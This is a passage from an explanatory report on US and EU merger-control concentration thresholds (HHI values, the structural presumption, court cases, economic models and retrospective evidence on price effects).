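That reading is hard to reconcile with the "clearly showing" language of 1963, and the appeals court relied on *General Dynamics* to justify the softer standard. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter and, according to the Congressional Research Service, has not decided a merger case on the merits since 1975. Lower courts therefore decide how much evidence it takes to rebut the presumption, which is the most important question about this trigger, and agencies can't settle it by changing the HHI figures.

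### Forty years of changing values

The first merger guidelines, in 1968, used market shares. The Justice Department introduced the HHI in 1982, treating a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of 100 as significant. Later editions kept those figures until 2010, when the agencies raised them to 2,500 and 200. In 2023 they restored the 1982 figures, which lawyers often describe as those of 1992 because the 1992 edition also used them.

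The 1992 edition dropped a separate rule about leading firms. Under the 1982 guidelines, the department was likely to challenge a market leader's purchase of any firm with at least 1 percent of the market if the leader had at least 35 percent and was about twice the size of the next firm. The 2023 share test resembles this rule but requires a larger target. A firm with 35 percent that buys one with 1 percent raises the HHI by only 70, too little to create a presumption today.

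The 2023 edition also removed two safe harbours. Since 2010, the agencies had indicated that they would not ordinarily challenge a merger that raised the HHI by less than 100 or left it below 1,500. Under the current text, the presumption does not apply to a merger below the thresholds, but the agencies no longer offer any assurance that they will ordinarily leave it unchallenged.

The agencies said they returned to 1,800 and 100 because these values better reflect the law and the risk of harm, in light of experience and evidence since 2010. They didn't identify that evidence in the guideline, and whether economics supports these figures is a separate question. Their legal case is better documented, since courts routinely cited the original thresholds before 2010, including in *FTC v. Heinz* (2001), which stopped a merger of two baby-food makers.

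The legal case for the share test is weaker. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, the Supreme Court required a significant increase in concentration as well as a large share, and the Congressional Research Service puts the HHI increase in that case at roughly 600. The 2023 guidelines require an increase of only 100. A merger that creates a firm with a 31 percent share and raises the HHI by 110 meets the test, but it increases concentration far less than the merger the Court condemned.

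### The 2023 values in court

Judges have accepted the 2023 Merger Guidelines with little resistance, partly because they have seldom needed the new parts. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that almost all the written opinions citing the guidelines did so for basic propositions that earlier editions also contained, most prominently the structural presumption.

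The first test came within weeks, in a case the FTC had brought to stop IQVIA, a health-data company, from buying a firm that places advertisements aimed at doctors. In a January 2024 opinion, a federal court in New York held that the FTC had established the presumption both by HHI levels and by a market share above 30 percent. The companies argued that later decisions had repudiated the presumption, but the court found that precedents from its own appeals court directly contradicted that argument.

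In October 2024 another judge of the same court stopped Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, from buying Capri, the owner of Michael Kors. The FTC argued that the companies competed in a market for "accessible luxury" handbags, where their combined share was about 59 percent. That share alone would contribute 3,481 points (59 squared) to the HHI after the merger. The judge found the 2023 values "persuasive" even though the agencies had adopted them less than a year earlier. Using them did not change the result, because the merger would also have raised a presumption under the 2010 values.

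In June 2024 a trial judge refused to stop Novant, a hospital group in North Carolina, from buying two hospitals from Community Health Systems, even though the FTC calculated a combined share of nearly 65 percent of inpatient care in part of the Charlotte region. That share implies an HHI above 4,200. The judge allowed the deal mainly because one of the hospitals was in decline and had poor prospects without a buyer. This was a *General Dynamics* argument, that past patient numbers overstated how hard the hospital would compete in future. An appeals court then halted the deal while it considered the case, and Novant gave up the purchase.

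In November 2025, the FTC failed to stop GTCR, an investment firm that owned the medical-coatings company Biocoat, from buying Biocoat's competitor Surmodics. The FTC put the two coatings companies' combined share at more than half of the market for coatings that device makers buy from outside suppliers, so the HHI would have exceeded 2,500. After the FTC sued, the companies agreed to sell part of Biocoat's business to Integer, a device manufacturer. A federal judge in Chicago concluded that the sale would preserve enough competition and let the merger proceed. Lawyers call defending a changed deal in this way "litigating the fix". Companies can change the deal after the agency has calculated its figures, and the court then has to predict how well the new owner will compete.

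None of the three cases with shares given here depended on whether the 2010 or 2023 thresholds applied. This is unsurprising, since agencies with limited budgets tend to litigate the mergers they are most likely to stop. Lowering the thresholds may have mattered more before litigation, by changing which deals agencies investigated and companies proposed. Court decisions can't measure that effect, just as counts of blocked mergers couldn't measure the deterrence that Wollmann found in filing data.

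Some of the mergers that worry the agencies most involve products that are not yet on sale. In January 2026 a federal court stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a developer of heart valves for patients whose aortic valve leaks. Edwards had already bought another developer of such a device. When the FTC sued, neither device was on sale in the United States, but they were the only two in American clinical trials. Without sales, revenue shares could not be calculated, but concentration could still be measured by counting competitors, which the merger would have reduced from two to one.

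### How the market settles the number

In several of these cases the parties mainly disputed how to define the market, because the definition can decide whether a presumption applies. Tapestry and Capri argued that shoppers choose among handbags at many prices, from mass-market brands to expensive European ones. If the judge had adopted a market with twice the sales of the FTC's, and the companies had made none of the added sales, their combined share would have fallen to 29.5 percent, just below the share threshold. That share contributes only 870 points to the HHI, so whether the merger still met the HHI test would have depended on the size of the other firms.

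The judge accepted the narrower market largely because the companies had used it themselves, referring to "accessible luxury" in internal documents and tracking each other's brands within it. Courts often rely on such evidence alongside the hypothetical monopolist test. It is useful because companies write it before they have a reason to argue about market boundaries, but relying on it also gives other companies' lawyers a reason to discourage such phrases.

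The FTC and the merging companies also disputed the market's boundary in the case of Kroger and Albertsons, two of the largest American supermarket chains. The FTC's main market included supermarkets and supercentres but left out warehouse clubs, limited-range discount grocers and online sellers. The companies said this ignored where people now buy food. The FTC's economist partly answered the objection by also calculating shares in a broader market of large-format stores. The companies had offered to sell 579 stores to a wholesaler, but in December 2024 a federal judge in Oregon doubted that the buyer could run them successfully and blocked the merger.

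Section 7 applies to any line of commerce in any part of the country, so a national chain can't defend high concentration in one town by pointing to low concentration elsewhere. The agency can present many local markets and several product definitions, and needs to succeed with only one. This makes it harder for merging companies to avoid the presumption by arguing for a single broad market, and gives the agency more chances to find a market that appears concentrated enough to trigger it.

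Companies can still win on this ground, as Meta did in November 2025. The FTC had sought to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram (2012) and WhatsApp (2014) under the law against monopolies instead of the merger statute. Its proposed market covered services for keeping up with friends and family and excluded TikTok and YouTube. The judge found that people increasingly used all of these services in similar ways, and that including TikTok alone was enough to defeat the FTC's case. The market had changed while the government investigated and litigated. A share threshold is particularly unreliable in an industry where the set of competing products changes within a few years.

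### How firmly the presumption binds

Only the Supreme Court or Congress can remove the presumption, but the agencies can change its HHI thresholds on their own. They can also keep the thresholds and sue less often, which companies would notice only from the agencies' enforcement record over time.

Even so, the values have been fairly stable. The original pair lasted 28 years and the next lasted 13. The current pair outlasted the administration that wrote it because Ferguson's memo of February 2025 kept it in force. Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, notes that the guidelines survived derision from the political right, and quotes Ferguson's complaint that rewriting them is "time consuming and expensive". This stability depends on officials continuing to think that a revision isn't worth the time and expense.

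A judge who finds new thresholds persuasive ten months after their adoption might be equally willing to accept higher ones from the next administration. But even if the federal agencies retreated from the presumption, anyone who sued could still rely on the appeals decisions that cited 1,800 and 100 before 2010. State attorneys general can bring their own merger cases, and in *California v. American Stores* (1990) the Supreme Court confirmed that a state could seek to break up a merger even after the FTC had settled with the companies.

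In a 2015 article, the appeals judge Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, argued that economists had abandoned the view of concentration on which *Philadelphia National Bank* relied, and that market shares alone should no longer shift any burden. Other critics accept some presumption but object to the agencies' use of the case, particularly because the merger in it would have raised the HHI by roughly 600 points, while the guidelines' threshold is an increase of 100. The Congressional Research Service raises a broader doubt, because the 2023 guidelines give market structure more weight than earlier editions did, while some lower courts have read the merger statute as primarily protecting economic welfare.

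Defenders reply that a merger case requires a prediction under uncertainty, and that somebody has to bear the risk of error. The words "may be" in Section 7 mean that the government does not have to prove that harm is certain. In its note to the OECD, the United States cites a paper by 26 economists, including former leaders of the agencies' economic staff under several administrations. They found support in economic theory for presuming harm when a merger increases concentration in an already concentrated market.

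The right to rebut the presumption answers much of the criticism, since *Baker Hughes* and the Surmodics case show that companies can win with very high shares. But this right helps less when a deal can't survive the delay. Merger agreements have closing deadlines, financing expires, and employees leave while the court deliberates. Tapestry and Capri abandoned their merger a few weeks after the judge temporarily stopped it, before any full trial. For some companies, the presumption is close to final in practice, which is a reason to be careful about extending it to mergers with small increases in concentration.

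### The European Union's opposite use of the same figures

European officials calculate the HHI in the same way but use it mainly to identify mergers that are probably harmless. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted new Merger Guidelines on 7 December 2026. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from the start of 2027. The thresholds discussed here are from the draft that the European Commission (2026) published on 30 April, and the adopted text may differ. In *The Commission's Proposed Merger Guidelines* (2026), Baker McKenzie considered major changes unlikely but expected companies to ask for more clarity about these thresholds.

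Under the draft, any one of four market structures may indicate that a merger between competitors does not significantly impede competition:

- the companies' combined share is below 25 percent;
- their combined share is below 50 percent and the HHI rises by less than 150;
- the HHI after the merger is below 1,000; or
- the HHI after the merger is between 1,000 and 2,000 and rises by less than 250.

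The merger of the two 10-percent firms meets the first of these, because their combined share is 20 percent. None of the other 14 possible mergers in that market meets any of them, and the American agencies would presume all 15 unlawful. The 28-percent firm's purchase of a tiny rival also gets opposite treatment. The American agencies presume it unlawful because the combined share is above 30 percent, while under the European draft the market's HHI, which is below 1,000, suggests that it is harmless.

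The draft also classes a market with an HHI above 2,000 as highly concentrated. If a merger leaves the index above that level after a "non-negligible" increase, the Commission requires substantial evidence against harm before it clears the deal. The example merger of two small firms leaves the HHI at 2,050 after a rise of 200, so it may fall under both this passage and the 25 percent indicator, and the draft has no rule for which prevails. The Commission also reserves the right to investigate mergers within the four indicators, for instance when the market is hard to define or one company is a recent entrant.

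Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft Merger Guidelines* compares the draft's figures with those in the previous guidelines, which had the same 25 percent share and the same indicators for markets with an HHI below 2,000. Above 2,000, the old guidelines had a safe harbour for any HHI increase of less than 150. The draft limits that safe harbour to companies with a combined share below 50 percent, so a dominant firm can't rely on it to buy small competitors one at a time. This change is smaller than it looks because the old guidelines already treated a share of 50 percent before the merger as a special circumstance.

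The demand for evidence above 2,000 resembles the American presumption but has a different legal effect. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2023, in a case about the mobile operator CK Telecoms, that the Merger Regulation contains no presumption for or against a merger. The Commission must conclude that significant harm is more likely than not, even when concentration is high. Very high market shares come closest to removing that requirement. Under the draft, a share of 50 percent or more over a sustained period is itself evidence of dominance, except in unusual circumstances, and a merger that creates or strengthens a dominant position counts as a significant impediment to competition.

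The two systems need different rules partly because different institutions decide merger cases. An American agency has to persuade a judge, so it benefits from a presumption that shifts the burden of producing evidence. The European Commission investigates the merger and decides the case itself, though the companies can then challenge its decision in court. It therefore has less need of a presumption to get past the first stage. Because the Commission has this discretion, companies need more assurance about how it will use it.

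That assurance has some legal force. Baker McKenzie explains that the Commission must justify any departure from its guidelines, a stronger obligation than the American agencies have under theirs. The 25 percent figure also appears in the preamble to the Merger Regulation, which the Commission can't change by rewriting its guidelines. Europe's firmest commitment is therefore about when companies can probably expect approval. The Commission still makes a fresh judgement about the mergers most likely to do harm.

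## What economic theory says a concentration threshold can predict

The American agencies have never published an economic derivation of their HHI values. In *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, Nocke and Whinston (2022) found no clear derivation behind the share limits of 1968 or the HHI values of 1982. The agencies did explain the 2010 revision, but their aim was to bring the published figures closer to their existing practice. Economists have since tried to work out what such figures can predict, and most start from a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838.

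### From market shares to profit margins

In the Cournot model, several firms sell an identical product. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price adjusts until all of it sells. Selling one more unit earns a firm the price minus the cost of making it, but also slightly lowers the price on all its other units. A firm with a large share loses more from that price drop, so it stops expanding while its margin is still wide.

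Let *P* be the price, *c* a firm's cost of producing one more unit, and *s* its market share as a fraction. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If total output is *Q*, one more unit lowers the price by *P*/(*eQ*). The firm sells *sQ* units, so it loses *Ps*/*e* on them. It stops expanding when this loss equals the gain on the extra unit, *P* − *c*. Dividing both by *P* gives the firm's price-cost margin:

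(*P* − *c*)/*P* = *s*/*e*

When each firm's margin is weighted by its market share, the firm contributes *s*²/*e* to the market average. The squared shares sum to the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average margin equals the HHI divided by the elasticity of demand.

In the six-firm market used earlier, the HHI is 1,850, or 0.185 on this scale. With an elasticity of 1.5, the average margin is 12.3 percent. After the two 10-percent firms merge, the HHI is 0.205 and the margin is 13.7 percent. These post-merger figures use the agencies' shortcut of adding the two firms' old shares. In the model, the merged firm cuts its output and rivals replace only part of it, so the merged firm's share is about 12 percent instead of 20. If the merger saves no costs, the price rises by between 1 and 2 percent, depending on the shape of the demand curve. The merged firm also earns less than the two firms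 earned separately, so in this model they would have no reason to merge unless merging reduced their costs.

The result requires identical products, a constant cost for each additional unit, and firms that neither coordinate nor face new entrants. Even then, a higher HHI doesn't always mean a higher price. If the most efficient firm finds a cheaper way to produce, it expands, the price falls, and the HHI rises.

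### The saving that leaves consumers unharmed

Nocke and Whinston calculated how much a merger must reduce the merging firms' costs to keep the price from rising. The price stays the same only if the merged firm chooses to produce as much as the two firms did before. It would then have their combined share, so by the margin equation its margin must equal the sum of theirs. The two 10-percent firms each have a margin of 6.7 percent, so the merged firm needs a margin of 13.3 percent. Its unit cost must therefore fall from 93.3 percent of the price to 86.7 percent, a saving of 7.1 percent.

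The other firms' shares don't enter this calculation. If the price doesn't move, they have no reason to change their output, whether the remaining 80 percent of sales belongs to four firms or forty. When the merging firms are the same size, the required saving is

√(Δ/2) / (*e* − √(Δ/2))

where Δ is the change in HHI on the scale from 0 to 1. The level of the HHI doesn't appear. For firms of different sizes, the saving also depends on how unequal they are. Nocke (2023), in *Presumption-Based Merger Control*, gives the example of two firms with a combined share of 40 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, they need a saving of 15.4 percent if each has 20 percent of the market, but 12 percent if one has 30 percent and the other 10.

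The formula can also be turned round to find the largest rise in HHI that leaves consumers unharmed for a given saving. These are Nocke and Whinston's figures for two equal firms:

| Elasticity of demand | 3% saving | 5% saving | 10% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 45 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 38 | 102 | 372 |
| 2 | 68 | 181 | 661 |
| 2.5 | 106 | 283 | 1,033 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the 2023 guidelines' limit of 100 on the rise in HHI is about right if a typical merger lowers costs by 5 percent, while the 2010 limit of 200 would require about 7 percent. A fixed limit is stricter in a narrowly defined market. Buyers there have more substitutes outside the market, so demand is more elastic and a larger rise in HHI is harmless.

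Many firms sell products that differ from their rivals' and compete by setting prices. Nocke and Whinston studied two standard models of such competition. In both, the required saving again depends on the merging firms' shares and not on how the rest of the market is divided. The required savings are smaller than in the Cournot model. In one of the two models, if a 1 percent price rise reduces a firm's sales by 5 percent, two firms with 10 percent of the market each need to save a little over 3 percent.

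Nocke and Whinston then turned to the American beer industry, using demand and cost estimates by Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg. They simulated all 390 possible mergers among five brewers in 39 local markets, under two versions of the estimates. An extra 100 points in the change in HHI raised the required saving by 2.4 or 3.2 percentage points, depending on the version. An extra 1,000 points in the level of HHI changed it by less than half a percentage point, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. With more flexible equations, they did find some effect of the level, but it was often small and not always in the same direction.

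The simulations also suggest that the 2010 guidelines erred mainly by letting harmful mergers through. If every merger cut costs by 3 percent, nearly all of those that met the 2010 presumption would still have harmed consumers. So would about two-thirds of those that left the HHI below 1,500, where the guidelines offered a safe harbour. The best cut-off based only on the change in the HHI was between 113 and 181, and it served consumers almost as well as judging each merger correctly. These mergers are hypothetical, and brewers might propose a different mix of mergers.

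Nocke and Whinston concluded that the 2010 thresholds were probably too lax unless the typical merger cuts costs by at least 5 percent, or new entrants and repositioned products hold prices down. They considered savings of that size unlikely but said the evidence was limited. Among the studies they review, Blonigen and Pierce found that mergers between American manufacturers increased market power without making plants more productive. Kulick found that ready-mix concrete plants became about 6 percent more productive after a nearby competitor bought them, but prices still rose. The 2023 guidelines moved in the direction Nocke and Whinston recommended by halving the limit on the change in concentration, but they kept a test based on the level of concentration.

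### The size of the harm

The required saving shows whether a merger hurts consumers but not by how much. For mergers without cost savings, Koh (2025), in *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers*, approximates the loss to consumers as the change in HHI multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is larger when the market is bigger and when buyers respond less to price, and it also depends on the merging firms' shares. The level of the HHI again does not enter the formula.

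In the logit model, a standard description of how consumers choose among competing brands, the coefficient for single-product firms depends on the merging firms' shares, *a* and *b*, through the factor 1/((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). This factor is 1.23 for two firms with 10 percent each and 2.04 for firms with 50 and 2 percent. Both mergers raise the HHI by 200, but the large firm's merger costs consumers about 65 percent more. Under Nocke and Whinston's formula, the large firm's merger requires a smaller saving, 3.8 percent against 7.1. This is compatible with Koh's result because the saving is a percentage of the merged firm's costs, and it applies to 52 percent of the market's output in the large firm's merger but only 20 percent in the other.

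In simulated mergers, Koh's formula usually came close to the exact loss to consumers, though it sometimes overestimated large losses. The simulations used the same demand models as the formula, so they test the approximation, not whether real buyers behave as those models assume. The formula could still help an agency with a limited budget set priorities, since a small rise in HHI in a very large market may cost consumers more than a large rise in a small one.

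### The 2023 values in simulated markets

Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025), in *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*, tested the current values. They generated 30,000 markets with four to nine firms each, drew cost savings at random between zero and 5 percent, and simulated one merger in each market. They counted a flagged merger that would lower prices as a false positive, and an unflagged merger that would raise prices by at least 2 percent as a false negative. They compared the 2010 and 2023 values with a screen that flags any merger raising the HHI by more than 200.

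| Screen | False positives, firms set prices | False negatives, firms set prices | False positives, firms set quantities | False negatives, firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 values | 14.5% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| 2023 values | 53.1% | 0.03% | 29.6% | 1.1% |
| Change above 200 only | 32.8% | 0% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

The false positive rate is the percentage of price-lowering mergers that a screen flags, and the false negative rate is the percentage of mergers raising prices by 2 percent or more that it misses. The 2023 values miss almost none of these harmful mergers, but they flag more than half of the beneficial ones when firms set prices. The screen based only on the change has lower rates of both errors than the 2023 values in both models.

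Wohlleben and Bernardini agree with Nocke and Whinston that the change in concentration matters more than the level, but the two studies support different conclusions about how strict a threshold should be. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. The mergers that only the 2023 thresholds flag raised prices by an average of 1 to 2 percent. Nocke and Whinston count any loss to consumers as harm, while Wohlleben and Bernardini treat price rises below 2 percent as neither a success nor a failure for the screen. A legislator would have to decide how much loss to consumers counts as harm before economists could recommend a threshold.

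### Coordination and the case for the level

All these results assume that firms act independently. But a few firms may keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. Economists call this tacit coordination, and the risk of it is the main argument for a threshold based on the level of concentration.

In the simplest version, *n* equal firms share the profit that a monopolist would earn. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, and then competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. Keeping prices high is therefore worthwhile only if firms value a dollar of next period's profit at 1 − 1/*n* dollars or more today. That is 80 cents for five firms and about 83 cents for six. If firms value next period's dollar at 82 cents, five can keep prices high but six can't, so a merger that reduces six to five would make coordination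 possible. A threshold of 1,800 would fall between the HHIs of five and six equal firms, but the critical number of firms depends on how much they value future profit.

The HHI entered the guidelines partly for this reason. In 1964 the economist George Stigler had linked the index to how easily firms can collude, and William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in 1982, admired that work. The American Antitrust Institute's *Reviving Merger Control* (2018) called for a stronger structural presumption, especially against mergers that make coordination more likely. Evidence from the beer industry supports this concern. Miller and Weinberg found signs of tacit coordination after Miller and Coors combined their American operations in 2008. Nocke and Whinston's simulations do not allow for such coordination.

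Wohlleben and Bernardini tested this argument too, using firms of unequal size. A merger softens ordinary competition, so rivals outside the merger have less to fear from a price war and more reason to undercut. The merging firms, however, usually become more willing to coordinate. Coordination requires every firm to take part, so the result depends on which firms were most reluctant before the merger. In the simulations, most mergers made coordination harder to sustain. The exceptions were mainly mergers between small firms that hardly changed the HHI. Firms of similar size coordinate more easily, but the HHI rises as firms become less equal, so it is a poor guide to the risk of coordination.

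That evidence comes from one model of a process economists don't fully understand, and the model covers only firms' incentives. Fewer firms may also find it easier to notice and punish a price cut, so the level of concentration may matter. But Nocke and Whinston knew of no general result connecting that level to the savings a merger would need when firms can coordinate. Coordination could justify having some threshold for the level, but it doesn't show that the threshold should be 1,800.

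A level test might also make sense for an authority that only wants to prevent large losses. In the Cournot model, when a merger's cost savings are too small to prevent consumer harm, consumers lose more if there are few other firms to replace the lost output. The beer data supported this under only one of the two versions of the demand estimates.

*Merger Policy with Merger Choice* (Nocke and Whinston, 2013) supports a stricter standard for mergers that cause a large change in the HHI, but not for mergers in markets that were already concentrated. It shows that when companies can choose among several deals, they sometimes propose a larger one that is worse for consumers, so an authority should be stricter with larger mergers. Larger mergers also leave a higher HHI, but the alternatives are in the same market and start from the same HHI, so ranking them by the final level is the same as ranking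 them by the change.

### Why an authority might bind itself

These models could also guide an official who decides each case separately, so they don't explain why anyone should fix a number in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares rules, whose content is settled before people act, with standards, whose content an adjudicator works out afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, both for courts and for people trying to work out what the law allows. Writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when similar cases arise often, as mergers do.

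Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex it is. Critics who object that numerical rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones are often objecting to the rules' simplicity. The HHI threshold ignores elasticity because its formula is simple, not because it was fixed in advance. Antitrust agencies could have published different limits for markets with different elasticities. That would be more accurate, but companies would then argue about elasticity as well as market definition.

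Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give a reason for binding even an authority that is well informed and wants what is best for society. In one of their examples, society would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best decision is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for protection that nobody would have needed if it could have committed itself to refuse. Its decision is sensible once the houses exist, but ignores that people built them because they expected protection.

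Completed mergers can create the same problem. Suppose a merger will cost consumers $50 million, and breaking it up after the companies have combined their factories would cost $80 million. An authority that decides then will leave the merger alone. Companies that expect this will merge, and consumers will lose $50 million. If the law required a break-up and the companies believed it would happen, they would not merge, and nobody would pay either cost. Reviewing mergers before they close avoids much of the problem because officials can act while the companies are still separate.

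The argument depends on companies believing the threat. They have less reason to believe it if the same authority can revise the number next year, although an agency that deals with companies repeatedly may build a reputation for keeping its word. If the number is wrong, commitment also forces the authority to carry out a response it knows to be harmful. Kydland and Prescott recommend predicting the effects of alternative rules and choosing one that works well, as governments do when they set the length of a patent. Choosing the number therefore still requires evidence.

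### Counting the errors

Imagine 1,000 proposed mergers, of which 10 percent are harmful. A screen flags 80 percent of the harmful mergers and 15 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 80 harmful mergers and 135 harmless ones, so about 37 percent of the flagged mergers are harmful. Most flags are false because harmless mergers are more common. If 30 percent of the proposed mergers were harmful, about 70 percent of those flagged by the same screen would be harmful.

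Whether 37 percent is accurate enough depends on what happens to a flagged deal. A rule that blocked every flagged deal would be worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a harmful merger were more than about 1.7 times the loss from stopping a harmless one (135 divided by 80). If a flag leads only to an investigation, the companies behind the 135 harmless mergers face delay and legal fees but can still close their deals, so lower accuracy may be acceptable.

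By the same arithmetic, a stricter threshold can flag many more harmless mergers while catching few more harmful ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 mergers would raise prices by at least 2 percent and the other 900 would lower them. Under Wohlleben and Bernardini's error rates for firms that set prices, moving from the 2010 values to the 2023 values would catch fewer than three more harmful mergers and flag about 347 more harmless ones. Under their rates for firms that set quantities, it would catch seven more harmful mergers and flag about 220 more harmless ones. These figures leave out mergers that would raise prices by less than 2 percent, and anyone who counts those as harmful would judge the stricter values more favourably.

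ICLE uses the error-cost framework to argue against lower filing thresholds and fewer safe harbours. But one kind of error is easier to correct than the other. Wohlleben and Bernardini point out that an agency can investigate a harmless merger and then clear it, whereas it may not get a second chance to investigate a harmful one that it let through. This favours a low threshold for starting a review and a higher one for any consequence that companies can't easily escape.

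### Using the number for other harms

All of this evidence concerns prices, mostly in established industries. Nocke cautions that the results apply to mature markets, where shares reflect lower costs or better products, and do not easily carry over to new, innovative industries. The models also leave out some harms that mergers can cause in mature industries. For example, if two factories hire from the same town, their merger may lower wages there even though their shares of national sales are tiny.

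Researchers nevertheless borrow the merger values for different purposes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, uses an HHI of 1,800 as a reference point for materials such as gallium, which comes almost entirely from one country. The danger in that case is that a government will cut off supply, and the damage would depend on stockpiles and how quickly other countries could start production. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies the merger bands to the ownership of digital tokens. Grouping addresses that belong to the same owner raised one token's HHI from 135 to 562. Both figures are low by merger standards, but those standards can't show whether a few holders could control the system.

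A concentration index can still be useful for such harms, but its threshold needs separate support. Someone would have to explain how concentration causes the harm, as the margin equation does for prices, and then check the threshold against actual outcomes. This is especially important for a trigger based on the level of concentration when there has been no merger, because the best-supported results concern the change in HHI that a merger causes. The index can also rise because a company has grown by finding a cheaper way to produce, in which case the Cournot model predicts that prices will fall.

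## Completed mergers and enforcement statistics

Economists can also check concentration thresholds against what happened after completed mergers. In a merger retrospective, they estimate what prices would have been without the merger and compare that with what buyers paid. Retrospectives can only cover mergers that went ahead, so they leave out deals that officials stopped or companies never proposed.

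### What happened to prices

In a 2014 book, the economist John Kwoka compiled published retrospective studies of mergers and found an average price increase of about 7.2 percent. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, warn that such compilations are biased by the choice of mergers. Economists tend to study deals that made the news, often because the authorities had doubts about them. Kwoka suggested that published studies may overrepresent borderline cases. If so, the 7.2 percent figure describes contentious mergers better than typical ones.

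Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided this problem by studying every deal above $280 million between 2006 and 2017 in which makers of packaged consumer goods sold competing products in the same area. The final sample had 47 deals and 129 product markets, according to the Kogod School of Business, where Stillerman teaches. The researchers estimated price trends and seasonal patterns from shop sales records for the two years before each merger, projected them forward, and compared the projection with actual prices over the next two years.

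In the version the *American Economic Review* published in August 2026, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that the average effect on prices was between a fall of 0.6 percent and a rise of 1.0 percent, depending on the method. The standard deviation is between 4.0 and 7.5 percentage points, so many mergers moved prices up or down by several percent. Price changes also don't measure all of the losses to consumers. In the December 2023 version, the merging firms sold about 7 percent less by volume after the average merger and cut the number of brands they sold nationally by about 4 percent.

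Studies of other industries have found larger effects. Hess and Wang (2025), in *Measuring Merger Effects with Revenue Data*, followed 3,759 horizontal mergers in Spain and found that markups, the ratio of price to the cost of an extra unit, rose by 5 to 6 percent. Markups can rise because costs fall, so this doesn't prove that customers paid more. Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Mergers that Matter*, studied American prescription drugs. Prices rose by more than 88 percent after deals that combined drugs for similar conditions and were not disclosed to regulators, but much less after disclosed deals. The consumer-goods deals were all large enough that companies would usually have had to notify the agencies, which may help explain their modest average effect.

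### How well concentration predicted the price changes

The 2023 version of the consumer-goods study sorts mergers by the 2010 guidelines' thresholds of 2,500 and 200. Prices across the market rose by about 3.9 percent after mergers that met the presumption and by about 1 percent after those in the safe harbour. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to nearly 6 percentage points.

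Even with a difference of 3 points, the two groups overlap a lot because individual mergers vary so much. If the price effects in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, prices would rise after about 74 percent of the mergers that met the presumption and 56 percent of those in the safe harbour. Meeting the presumption makes a price rise more likely, but it is weak evidence about any single merger.

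A merger between national companies can raise concentration sharply in one city and barely change it in another. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore also compared cities within each merger. The table shows how many percentage points more the merging firms' prices rose than they did in cities where the HHI was below 1,500 and rose by less than 100.

| HHI in the city after the merger | Rise under 100 | Rise of 100–200 | Rise over 200 |
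|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,500 | Baseline | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,500–2,500 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Above 2,500 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Prices rose more where the merger added more than 200 points to the HHI, as theory predicts. They also rose more where the HHI level was high, even if the merger added less than 100 points. This supports a test based on the level, although most of the economic models gave little reason to expect that the level would matter. But comparing whole mergers instead of cities gives the opposite result: prices rose about 1.3 points less when the average HHI was 1,000 points higher. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to selection. Companies in a very concentrated market probably go ahead with a merger only if they have a good case for it, such as large cost savings. In its summary of the final version, the Kogod School names the change in HHI and the merging firms'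 share as useful predictors, but not the level.

In *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, Shapiro (2024) argues that retrospectives are not nearly precise enough to justify the agencies' return to thresholds of 1,800 and 100. Shapiro helped write the 2010 guidelines and so has a stake in the argument, but the city comparison supports it. None of the comparison's categories begins at 1,800, so it can't show whether that threshold works better than 1,600 or 2,200.

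Bhattacharya and colleagues claim only that the results support screening mergers by both the level of the HHI and the change in it. They also point to price rises in very concentrated cities where the HHI rose by less than 100, a category that the 2010 guidelines treated as a safe harbour. These findings are a good argument against abandoning concentration screens, but they are too imprecise to identify the right thresholds or to favour 2,500 over 1,800.

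Merger simulations forecast prices from estimates of demand and costs. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 101 consumer-goods mergers. The simulations usually predicted larger price changes than occurred, but they were better than the structural presumptions at identifying mergers with large price changes. They also take more work than the presumptions, because an agency needs detailed sales data to run them.

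### What followed a second request

The FTC's *Horizontal Merger Investigation Data* (2013) covers 264 mergers between competitors that the agency investigated from 1996 to 2011. The staff divided them into 1,372 markets and recorded whether the agency sought relief in each one, for instance by requiring the companies to sell a business. In FTC (2007), an earlier edition, the staff explained that they also counted a case as "enforced" if the companies abandoned the deal after a full investigation.

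Nocke and Whinston reproduce the results for the 1,359 markets with HHI figures in an online appendix. Their percentages imply these counts of markets in which the FTC acted:

| HHI after the merger | Rise under 100 | Rise of 100–199 | Rise of 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,800 | 0 of 14 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 39 of 78 (50%) |
| 1,800–2,399 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 95 of 151 (63%) |
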